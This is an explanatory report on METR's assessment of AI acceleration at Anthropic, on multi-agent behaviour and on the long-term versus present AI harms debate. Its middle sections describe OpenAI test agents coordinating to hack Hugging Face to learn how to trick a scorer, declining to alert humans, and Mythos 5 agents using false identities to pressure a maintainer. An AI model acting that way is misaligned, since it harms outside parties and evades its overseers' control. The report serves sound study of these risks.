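Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's main estimate is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed, though according to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue this. Because some models are unreleased, outsiders may learn of an acceleration only months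 after it has begun.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in the rate of progress, not its share of the research. On the main estimate, the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it contributed 0.72, and the rate without it would be about 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

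That is far below what the staff report. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. If the 12-fold figure were accurate, it would count against the idea of a runaway loop, because an enormous increase in research labour would have produced only a modest gain in progress. But the staff probably overestimated, as the programmers did in the 2025 trial.

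Interviewees told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his reply in full. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say by how much.

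METR says its estimate could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, or because AECI has sometimes lagged behind the models' effects in the real world. It could be too high if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. For example, if the index rose by 15 points a year in that period and by 28.5 afterwards, the estimated acceleration would be 1.9 times. But if a normal rate would have been 20 points a year, the real acceleration would be only about 1.4 times.

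Another problem is that results on well-specified tasks, whose answers a program or a language model can grade, may not hold for other tasks. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define.

### What Anthropic removed

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and state whether they depended on removed material, which they did. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

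METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it, though thezvi takes METR to be implying that there is a stronger case than the published one. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

There is some reason to trust that judgement. METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. Most of those on the project changed their minds after seeing the data, though some disagreement remained. However, Anthropic chose to invite METR, and did so while preparing to sell shares to the public, when news of rapid progress could attract investors. Salvaggio calls the assessment "commissioned", which is fair if it means that Anthropic asked for it, but not that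 Anthropic paid for it.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speedup would give others a roadmap. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Future outside assessments may be more open. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports a separate arrangement from October, under which six METR employees work with internal tools and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

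METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning in its safety rules.

### Why a doubled rate is not yet an explosion

In an intelligence explosion, the rate of progress has to keep rising. METR found that the rate had roughly doubled, which is compatible with very different futures. Here are three, with progress measured in years' worth at the pace before October 2025:

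| Year ending in October | The rate rises once | It rises by the same amount each year | It doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2027 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2028 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2029 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Total for 2027–2029 | 6 | 12 | 28 |

The columns differ only after the first two rows, so we can't tell from data up to October 2026 which future we are in.

The growth model allows for the first column even if AI is causing the acceleration. Anthropic handed a large amount of research work to AI within about a year, which added a lot of research labour at once. Even if r, the return to research, were below 1, progress would speed up during such a handover and then slow again. A stronger sign of an explosion would be a rate of progress that kept rising as models improved, by more than growth in staff and computing power could explain.

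METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would stop further progress in the next 12 months, so it considers a still faster acceleration a significant risk. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. The forecast also doesn't cover limits that are a year and a half away.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether AI progress is speeding up. The research group fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which climbs ever more steeply towards infinity at a fixed date. It then checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. By April 2026, three of the four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. One good invention can speed up progress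 without a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Only repeated gains would show that AI was producing the inventions.

The growth rate of a total can also rise when none of its parts is growing faster than before. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company starts with 90% of revenue and triples it every year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold every year. Total revenue then rises 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate is constant. METR's main estimate avoids this particular problem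 because it follows a single company.

### Naam's critique

Five weeks before METR published its assessment, the futurist Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop of AI improving AI was far too weak to run away. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects it to progress faster than nearly any other technology. But he says that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

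If he means strength in the same sense as Cunningham and colleagues, each trip around the loop now returns only 0.1 to 0.2 of what went in. Their rough figure was a little under 0.6, which means the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger to reach the threshold. Both estimates are below the threshold, but by very different amounts.

METR's assessment conflicts most directly with Naam's claim that there are no signs of acceleration. He had no data on the unreleased models, and the public record looked much more like a steady trend. The assessment doesn't refute his claim for the industry as a whole, because it covered one company, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

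Naam also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. METR's finding about computing power doesn't answer this argument. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration, but progress may still depend on that computing power growing at its old rate. If Anthropic stopped buying chips, the doubled rate of progress might not last.

His claim of sharply diminishing returns is somewhat less well supported, because METR saw no strong sign of them inside Anthropic. But outsiders can't check this without the redacted analysis. METR's assessment doesn't conflict with his argument that real research is harder than benchmarks, because its main estimate comes from benchmarks.

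METR did not estimate whether the loop could sustain itself, which is the subject of Naam's central claim. A 1.6-fold gain from AI suggests that the loop has some effect, but comparing that gain with his threshold requires knowing how much each further improvement in the models adds to research. Naam calls for better data and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be underestimating it too.

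### Whether better test scores mean better research

Salvaggio, writing after METR's assessment, argues that rising benchmark scores are real improvements but don't show that models are getting better at everything self-improvement requires. Developers now train models by rewarding answers that a program can check, and the benchmarks contain the same kind of task. He concedes that programming, a large part of AI research, can also be checked this way.

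He supports this with an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents were given the research questions of unpublished papers and had to design and run their own studies. The human researchers who wrote the papers then judged the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they failed at the research. They used feedback poorly and kept going after an approach had clearly failed. However, the experiment covered only two papers, and the agents worked without the human direction that Anthropic's staff provide. It is therefore better evidence against AI doing research alone than against AI speeding up a human team.

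Discoveries might be a better measure than test scores, because nobody knows the answers in advance. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. Algorithms matter most for the self-improvement loop, because a better training algorithm can directly improve the next model. But a count of discoveries can rise without any help from AI, for example if twice as many people start looking for software flaws. It also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as an important one.

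### What the "self" is in self-improvement

Salvaggio also asks what is improving itself. AI agents currently run as many instances of the same trained model, so their ideas tend to be alike. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone near its own loudspeaker, where each pass amplifies the same noise. The loop can improve something only if it has a source of variety and a way to judge which results are good. A company that automates an improvement is betting that an automatic signal can replace human judgement.

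This objection is strong against a loop made only of models that grade one another. It is weaker against a loop that includes experiments, because a failed training run gives a model new information even if the model designed the run. Anthropic's loop also isn't closed, because people still choose many of the questions and oversee the work that Claude leads.

METR therefore measured the acceleration of a company, including its staff, its chips and, by August, about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform. In the growth model, it doesn't matter whether those agents form a single self, as long as they add to the research labour.

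## How groups of AI agents have behaved in practice

Many of today's AI agents are instances of a single model, so if copies of an AI tend to act as one, groups of these agents should show some sign of it. In the largest case so far, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at attacking software, and meant each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the attackers were instances of one internal research model,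 and the rest were probably all instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. OpenAI reports that its agents had already communicated in unexpected ways in May.

Most agents that turned to the board had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are like this. Agents with impossible tasks attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

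The agents already had answers that the scorer would have accepted. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got their answers, but OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so hundreds of agents worked for days on a problem that didn't exist. They were united partly by a shared mistake, and asking more copies that had read the same paper would probably not have corrected it.

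### How the agents divided the work

One agent organised much of the early work. It joined about ten hours after the board began, took over the notes of an agent with the same task, and assigned research projects to others, who often passed parts of them on to other agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Other coordinators became more important during the attack and assigned agents to "lanes", each covering one part of the job.

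The agents made up rules as they worked. An agent could own a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated because the rules allowed only the owner to replace the file. It checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

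Some agents also took risks for the group. Certain experiments could ruin a volunteer's chance of passing, so recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. One volunteer promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told the volunteer that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The volunteer's written reasoning suggests that it gave in.

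Cooperation sometimes broke down. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another asked everyone to hold off, found that someone had changed its files anyway, and suspected recklessness or malice. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. The accident doesn't show that their goals differed, but at least one agent worried about a malicious impostor.

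METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. However, during the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

### Who objected and who stayed out

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

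One agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another kept going but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to get access to some data. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a person, and the third agent obeyed. METR thinks the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack, so its objection was fairly narrow. Overall, ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

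No agent alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the probability that none would do so would have been about 6 in a million, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Either nearly all of them had the same disposition, or similar circumstances stopped them. Some, for example, saw no obvious way to reach a person.

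METR doesn't explain why the other 500 or so agents on the board took no part in the attack, but timing probably accounts for most of them. If 90% of the 533 agents on the board during those four hours joined, only about 50 of them stayed out. The other 450 or so were not on the board then, and some had stopped running before the attack began, so the 500 were not a group that objected to the attack.

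The 90% figure also leaves out agents that never used the board. Even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000, only 6% of the agents OpenAI launched posted there. The others may have had tasks they could complete, or may never have found the board. High agreement among agents that had already chosen to cooperate is weaker evidence than the same agreement among all copies would be.

Knowledge of the incident is also limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated.

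### One model, different runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had internet access and worked without some of the usual safety filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

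| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in about a fifth of its runs and took none in the other 34. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which used false identities to press a software maintainer to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused. Because one effort accounted for most of the actions, the number of runs with such actions is a better measure of how often the model misbehaves than the total number of actions.

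This resembles the inconsistency between attempts that error-incoherence measures, but the attempts weren't identical. The institute used two versions of the test environment, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt isn't the full explanation, because in some runs agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

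The runs also influenced one another. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used these accounts. Instances of a model can therefore differ in whether they break the rules, while those that do break them can still help one another.

### Why teams of agents fail

Developers also build teams of agents on purpose, and these teams often coordinate badly. The best-known study is by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *ToMAS* (2026), it identified 14 types of failure in 1,642 annotated traces (records of what agents did in a run) from seven software frameworks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) attributes about 37% of the study's failures to poor coordination between agents, 42% to faults in the system's design, such as unclear roles, and the rest to failures to check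 the work or to stop at the right time. These percentages may not cover all 1,642 traces, because the study grew over time. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier edition with five frameworks and 150 tasks.

These are shares of failures, not of runs. If a team failed in 40% of its runs and each failure had one cause, about 15% of all runs would fail because of poor coordination.

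AI agents can coordinate poorly without having rival goals. Often one agent fails to pass on information, or two agents make different assumptions. *Global Coherence* (2026) argues that a team can be wrong even when every member is right. Suppose two purchasing agents each see $100 in a shared account and each spend $70. Both read the balance correctly, but together they overspend by $40. Perfect copies with the same goal could make the same mistake. In the paper's experiments, changing how the models reasoned didn't remove failures of this general kind, but supplying the missing information did.

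*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that run on newer models and work for different people or organisations. It covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, from legal work with shared goals to negotiations with opposed ones. Agents had a directory of the others but often contacted nobody unless the task specified who held a missing document. Some then reported that a document had not been provided, although an agent they hadn't contacted had it.

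No agent in these runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. If one agent wrongly said it had no access to something, the whole team could come to believe it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar finding, that pressure to agree in a debate can suppress a correct minority view. Agents can therefore fail by agreeing too readily as well as by cooperating too little.

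The agents on the message board, by contrast, eagerly looked for one another, tested one another's methods, and quickly refuted a false prediction. Ability may not explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models in both cases. Many of the agents on the board couldn't complete their tasks alone, so they had more reason to ask for help. They could also test many of the claims they read there.

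Cemri and colleagues thought better models wouldn't be enough to fix all these failures, because even organisations of sophisticated people can fail badly if their structure is flawed (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). But studies of failure can make teams look worse than they are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for instance, examined only discussions that ended in wrong answers. The Hugging Face incident can make teams look better than they are, because it became famous for how much the agents coordinated.

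### What explains the unity and the division

Shared training probably explains some of the unity on the message board. The agents understood terse messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, perhaps because instances of the same model had written them. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. But one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so their eagerness to collaborate may have come from that training rather than from being copies.

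Their shared situation may matter more. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. People trapped in a building would also cooperate to find the exit, however different they were. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of METR's investigators, suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication useful.

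That explanation doesn't fully account for the agents that volunteered for risky experiments. But many of the volunteers believed they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. The agent that invented one of these experiments cancelled its own attempt minutes before it submitted its answer, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

The timing of the attack helps distinguish between these explanations. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of a breakthrough. Their training was the same before and after, so training alone can't explain the rise. The information available to them had changed, although training may explain why nearly all of them responded to it in the same way.

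The division could come from different contexts or from chance. Each agent had its own task, budget and history, and a language model chooses its words partly at random, so even identical instances can diverge. Researchers could test this by restarting the agent that refused from just before its decision, perhaps 100 times. The more often it refused, the more likely it would be that something in its context was responsible rather than chance. METR couldn't run this test because OpenAI had deactivated the research model.

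### From today's agents to a superintelligence

These agents ran for only days and didn't rewrite their own goals or build successors, so the incident doesn't test the theory that self-improvement removes conflict. They could also all get what they wanted at once, since a general trick for fooling the scorer would have worked for every agent. Copies of a superintelligence that each wanted computing power for themselves would have much more reason to fight.

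A superintelligence might also avoid the mistakes that today's teams of agents make. It could keep better records, check claims at their source, and design its copies to share information. So neither the 90% that joined the attack nor the 37% of failures due to poor coordination is a good estimate of how united a superintelligence would be.

### Harm without full agreement

The agents reached private data at Hugging Face even though one agent refused to help, others limited what they did, and about 500 agents on the board never joined in. When one agent refuses, the others can carry on without it.

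In a large group, even an uncommon tendency is likely to appear somewhere. Suppose each copy of a model has a 21% chance of taking unsanctioned action, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 did so. If 20 copies act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 99%. If the copies can communicate, that one can also pass its methods to the rest.

Disagreement protects people if the group obeys vetoes or if dissenters warn someone outside the group. The agents on the message board obeyed the veto on emailing a researcher, but none of them vetoed the attack as a whole or warned a human.

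## Whether long-term risks should come before present harms

AI already harms people. Some programs that help make decisions about people repeat the biases in their training data, and some users make pornographic fakes or spread false news with AI. A superintelligence out of human control could do far more damage, but it doesn't exist yet, and nobody knows whether progress will become uncontrollably fast or whether the resulting AI would act as one agent. People therefore disagree about which problem should get priority for funding, researchers and legislation.

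### How the dispute started

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", according to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023).

The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by critics of large language models. Three days after the letter appeared, the critics replied in a statement from the research institute DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They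 also thought it made machines seem responsible for what companies did with them. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected, such as artists and gig workers, to have a say.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Goudarzi, 2023). A few weeks later the journal *Nature* published an editorial with the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it, the editors argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another, which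 attracts investment to technology companies and weakens calls to regulate them. They also argued that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and excludes everyone else.

### The case for putting long-term risks first

People who worry about superintelligence argue that an extra dollar or hour does more good when spent on preventing a catastrophe. Few of them say that present harms don't matter.

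Part of their case is the number of people at stake. An AI that wiped out humanity would kill about eight billion people and prevent all later generations. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He estimates that about one commercial flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and treats that as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could wipe out the species. He was replying to *Nature*'s editors, who he thought had dismissed the concerns of leading scientists without having comparable expertise.

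People can use Price's rule to decide when to take a risk seriously, but not how much to spend on it. He wants institutions to handle long-term and present risks together.

Another argument is that extinction is irreversible. A company can withdraw a biased hiring program, compensate the applicants and try again. Most safety rules come from this kind of experience, but people would probably have only one chance to build a superintelligence safely.

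Preparation also takes time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and the danger it addresses arrives in eight, diplomats have to start before anyone can see the danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei had already warned in January 2026 that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage unless people acted quickly and well.

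This is a good argument for starting early, but an early start can be cheap. A small team could draft a treaty while most of the money went to present harms.

### The case for putting present harms first

Some victims of today's AI are already known. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

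People working on present harms can also get better evidence of whether their work helped than people working on controlling superintelligence, who may never find out. Suppose a program that assesses benefit claims wrongly rejects 4% of claimants, and a new rule requiring the agency to audit the program halves that share. Among 100,000 claimants, 2,000 fewer people lose money they are owed. Anyone with access to the records can check this within a year, and the rule can be repealed if it fails.

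*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the one-sentence statement, argues that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It argues that the industry leaders who signed the statement should have shut down their data centres at once if they really thought that current AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone. It concludes that they didn't believe this, and that extinction was therefore less pressing than the pandemic or the war in Ukraine.

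Critics also suspect AI companies' motives. Hanna and Bender wrote in Scientific American that the companies use frightening research reports to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) quotes the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, who thought the one-sentence statement was an attempt to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. Quartz read Amodei's January warning as partly a "positioning statement" for his company.

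A company's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but the claim may still be true. Hinton left his job at Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, so his warnings are hard to explain as marketing. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that industries such as tobacco have usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that exaggerated the danger of AI would risk stricter regulation now. But Bryson's suspicion could still be right, because a company that expects regulation anyway has reason to prefer rules about machines it hasn't built yet.

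Some who put present harms first still leave room for long-term work. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously but think extreme hopes and fears about superintelligence lead to bad policy. Brookings recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on urgent risks while making sure they understand the existential risk.

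### Treating them as one problem

Sætra and Danaher think the dispute over whether long-term risks should come before present harms would look strange to professional risk managers. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its whole business may be obsolete. If one executive raises the first problem and another raises the second, a competent board plans for both.

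They suggest placing each AI risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. In their tentative version, runaway AI that causes extinction is unlikely but has a very high impact, while biased decisions are almost certain and have a lower impact. An organisation can then tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it. Regulators might reasonably decide to tolerate the risk of extinction for now and act on bias, or to act on both.

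The grid helps people state their disagreement, but it doesn't resolve it. Sætra and Danaher say that the effort spent on each risk should be proportionate to its size, but the two sides disagree about that size. They also expect some critics to refuse to use the grid. Emily Bender says that people who worry about extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Others regard the choice of which risks to put on the grid as political from the start.

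Present harms and long-term risks may also be causally linked. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated fakes led two governments to distrust each other's messages, a nuclear crisis between them would be harder to calm. Reducing such fakes would then reduce both present harms and the risk of nuclear war.

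The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support shared remedies for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming a separate species. They mean this as a description of AI today, a forecast, and a recommendation about how to treat it. In a talk on the paper, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: inventing a method, such as language models; building products with it, such as a code editor; and the spread of those products. Each stage takes time, so even a sudden advance in a laboratory changes society gradually.

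*AI as Normal Technology*, as the blogger oliviahelens summarises it in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, advises governments to try to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient. It advises against drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence, because they would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A hospital that can keep working when its network fails, for example, is better off whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI. A legal review in Jotwell notes that the paper's argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

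The blogger objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, even if jobs in 2035 look familiar. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes the forecast more directly. Its writers also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. They deny that advanced AI will spread slowly or that people could safely control it without aligning its goals with theirs.

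Two groups with very different forecasts for AI agreed on many remedies in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote together for Asterisk in November 2025. Three members of the *AI 2027* team gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both groups wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

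This is probably the best evidence for shared remedies, because the two groups had little reason to agree unless the remedies made sense under both forecasts. The list doesn't cover every remedy, though. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which would do nothing for someone whose claim an existing program has wrongly rejected. Conversely, removing biased text from training data might do little to control a superintelligence.

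### An example with invented numbers

When remedies compete, people often compare their expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people and a research programme would cut that to 0.99%. That reduction of 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, would save an expected 800,000 lives.

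That assumes the programme works. If there is only one chance in a thousand that it does, it is worth 800 expected lives.

For the same money, a government could check the software that hospitals use to decide which patients to treat first. Suppose this has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives. That is 900 expected lives, slightly more than for the AI programme. But if the AI programme's chance of working is 1 in 800 rather than 1 in 1,000, it is worth 1,000 expected lives and is the better choice. Nobody can tell those two chances apart for a kind of research that has no track record.

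The starting risk matters just as much. In each row below, the AI programme removes a hundredth of the risk if it works:

| Risk of extinction without the programme | Chance that the programme works | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 1% | certain | 800,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 80,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 800 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | 8 |

The hospital programme beats the AI programme in the last two rows and loses in the others.

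The sum also depends on moral choices. If extinction would prevent 100 future lives for every person now alive, and those lives count equally, the 800 becomes 80,800. Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing would leave it at 800. Many present harms aren't deaths, so to include a pornographic fake or a wrongly refused benefit in the same sum, someone has to decide how many such harms are as bad as one death.

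### Objections to such sums

One objection is that the probabilities are made up. Price replies that people who manage risks nearly always work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, and that they can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

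The example supports Price's view that people should listen to engineers. It also shows how far apart estimates can be, even for a machine that had flown before. The two figures differ by a factor of 1,000, as do 800,000 and 800. Two people can use a calculation with inputs like these to find out what they disagree about, but not to settle who is right.

Another objection is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. Even if you think there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that he can do it, handing over the wallet saves 1,000 expected lives. Something must be wrong with maximizing expected lives saved if it lets anyone win an argument by naming a big enough number.

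Price answers that experts can help to tell serious warnings from absurd ones, and that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. The average in AI Impacts' latest survey was 18.3%. This is a good reply about the risk itself, but it works less well for a particular programme, which might have only a tiny chance of making the difference. In the example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a 1-in-10,000 reduction is one chance in 10 million.

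A defender could say that funders should judge many programmes together. If 1,000 programmes each have one chance in a thousand of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. But that figure holds only if the programmes succeed or fail independently. If they all rely on the assumption that a superintelligence would have one fixed goal, and that assumption is wrong, they could all fail.

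A programme could also do harm. *Nature*'s editors feared that talk of doomsday would speed up the race to build AI. If a programme has one chance in a thousand of reducing the risk and two chances in a thousand of increasing it by the same amount, the expected result is a loss of 800 lives. Programmes against present harms can backfire too, but people are more likely to notice and stop them.

Finally, comparing lives saved leaves out who caused the harm. If a company's product injures people, the company owes them something, even if the money would save more lives elsewhere. "Stochastic Parrots" similarly argues that builders should be accountable. This obligation is a strong reason to make companies pay for the harm they do, but it doesn't determine how a government should divide its own research budget.

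### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is partly empirical. Swoboda and colleagues break it into steps. Talk of extinction is supposed to increase investment in AI, let executives dominate the debate, let companies steer it towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws about future AI. These effects are then supposed to draw attention away from present harms.

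They find little support for any of this. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains the rise better than talk of extinction does. Lawmakers didn't ignore present harms either. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

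These examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while people talk about extinction, but not whether politicians would have done more without that talk. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, because a few measures help with only one kind of risk.

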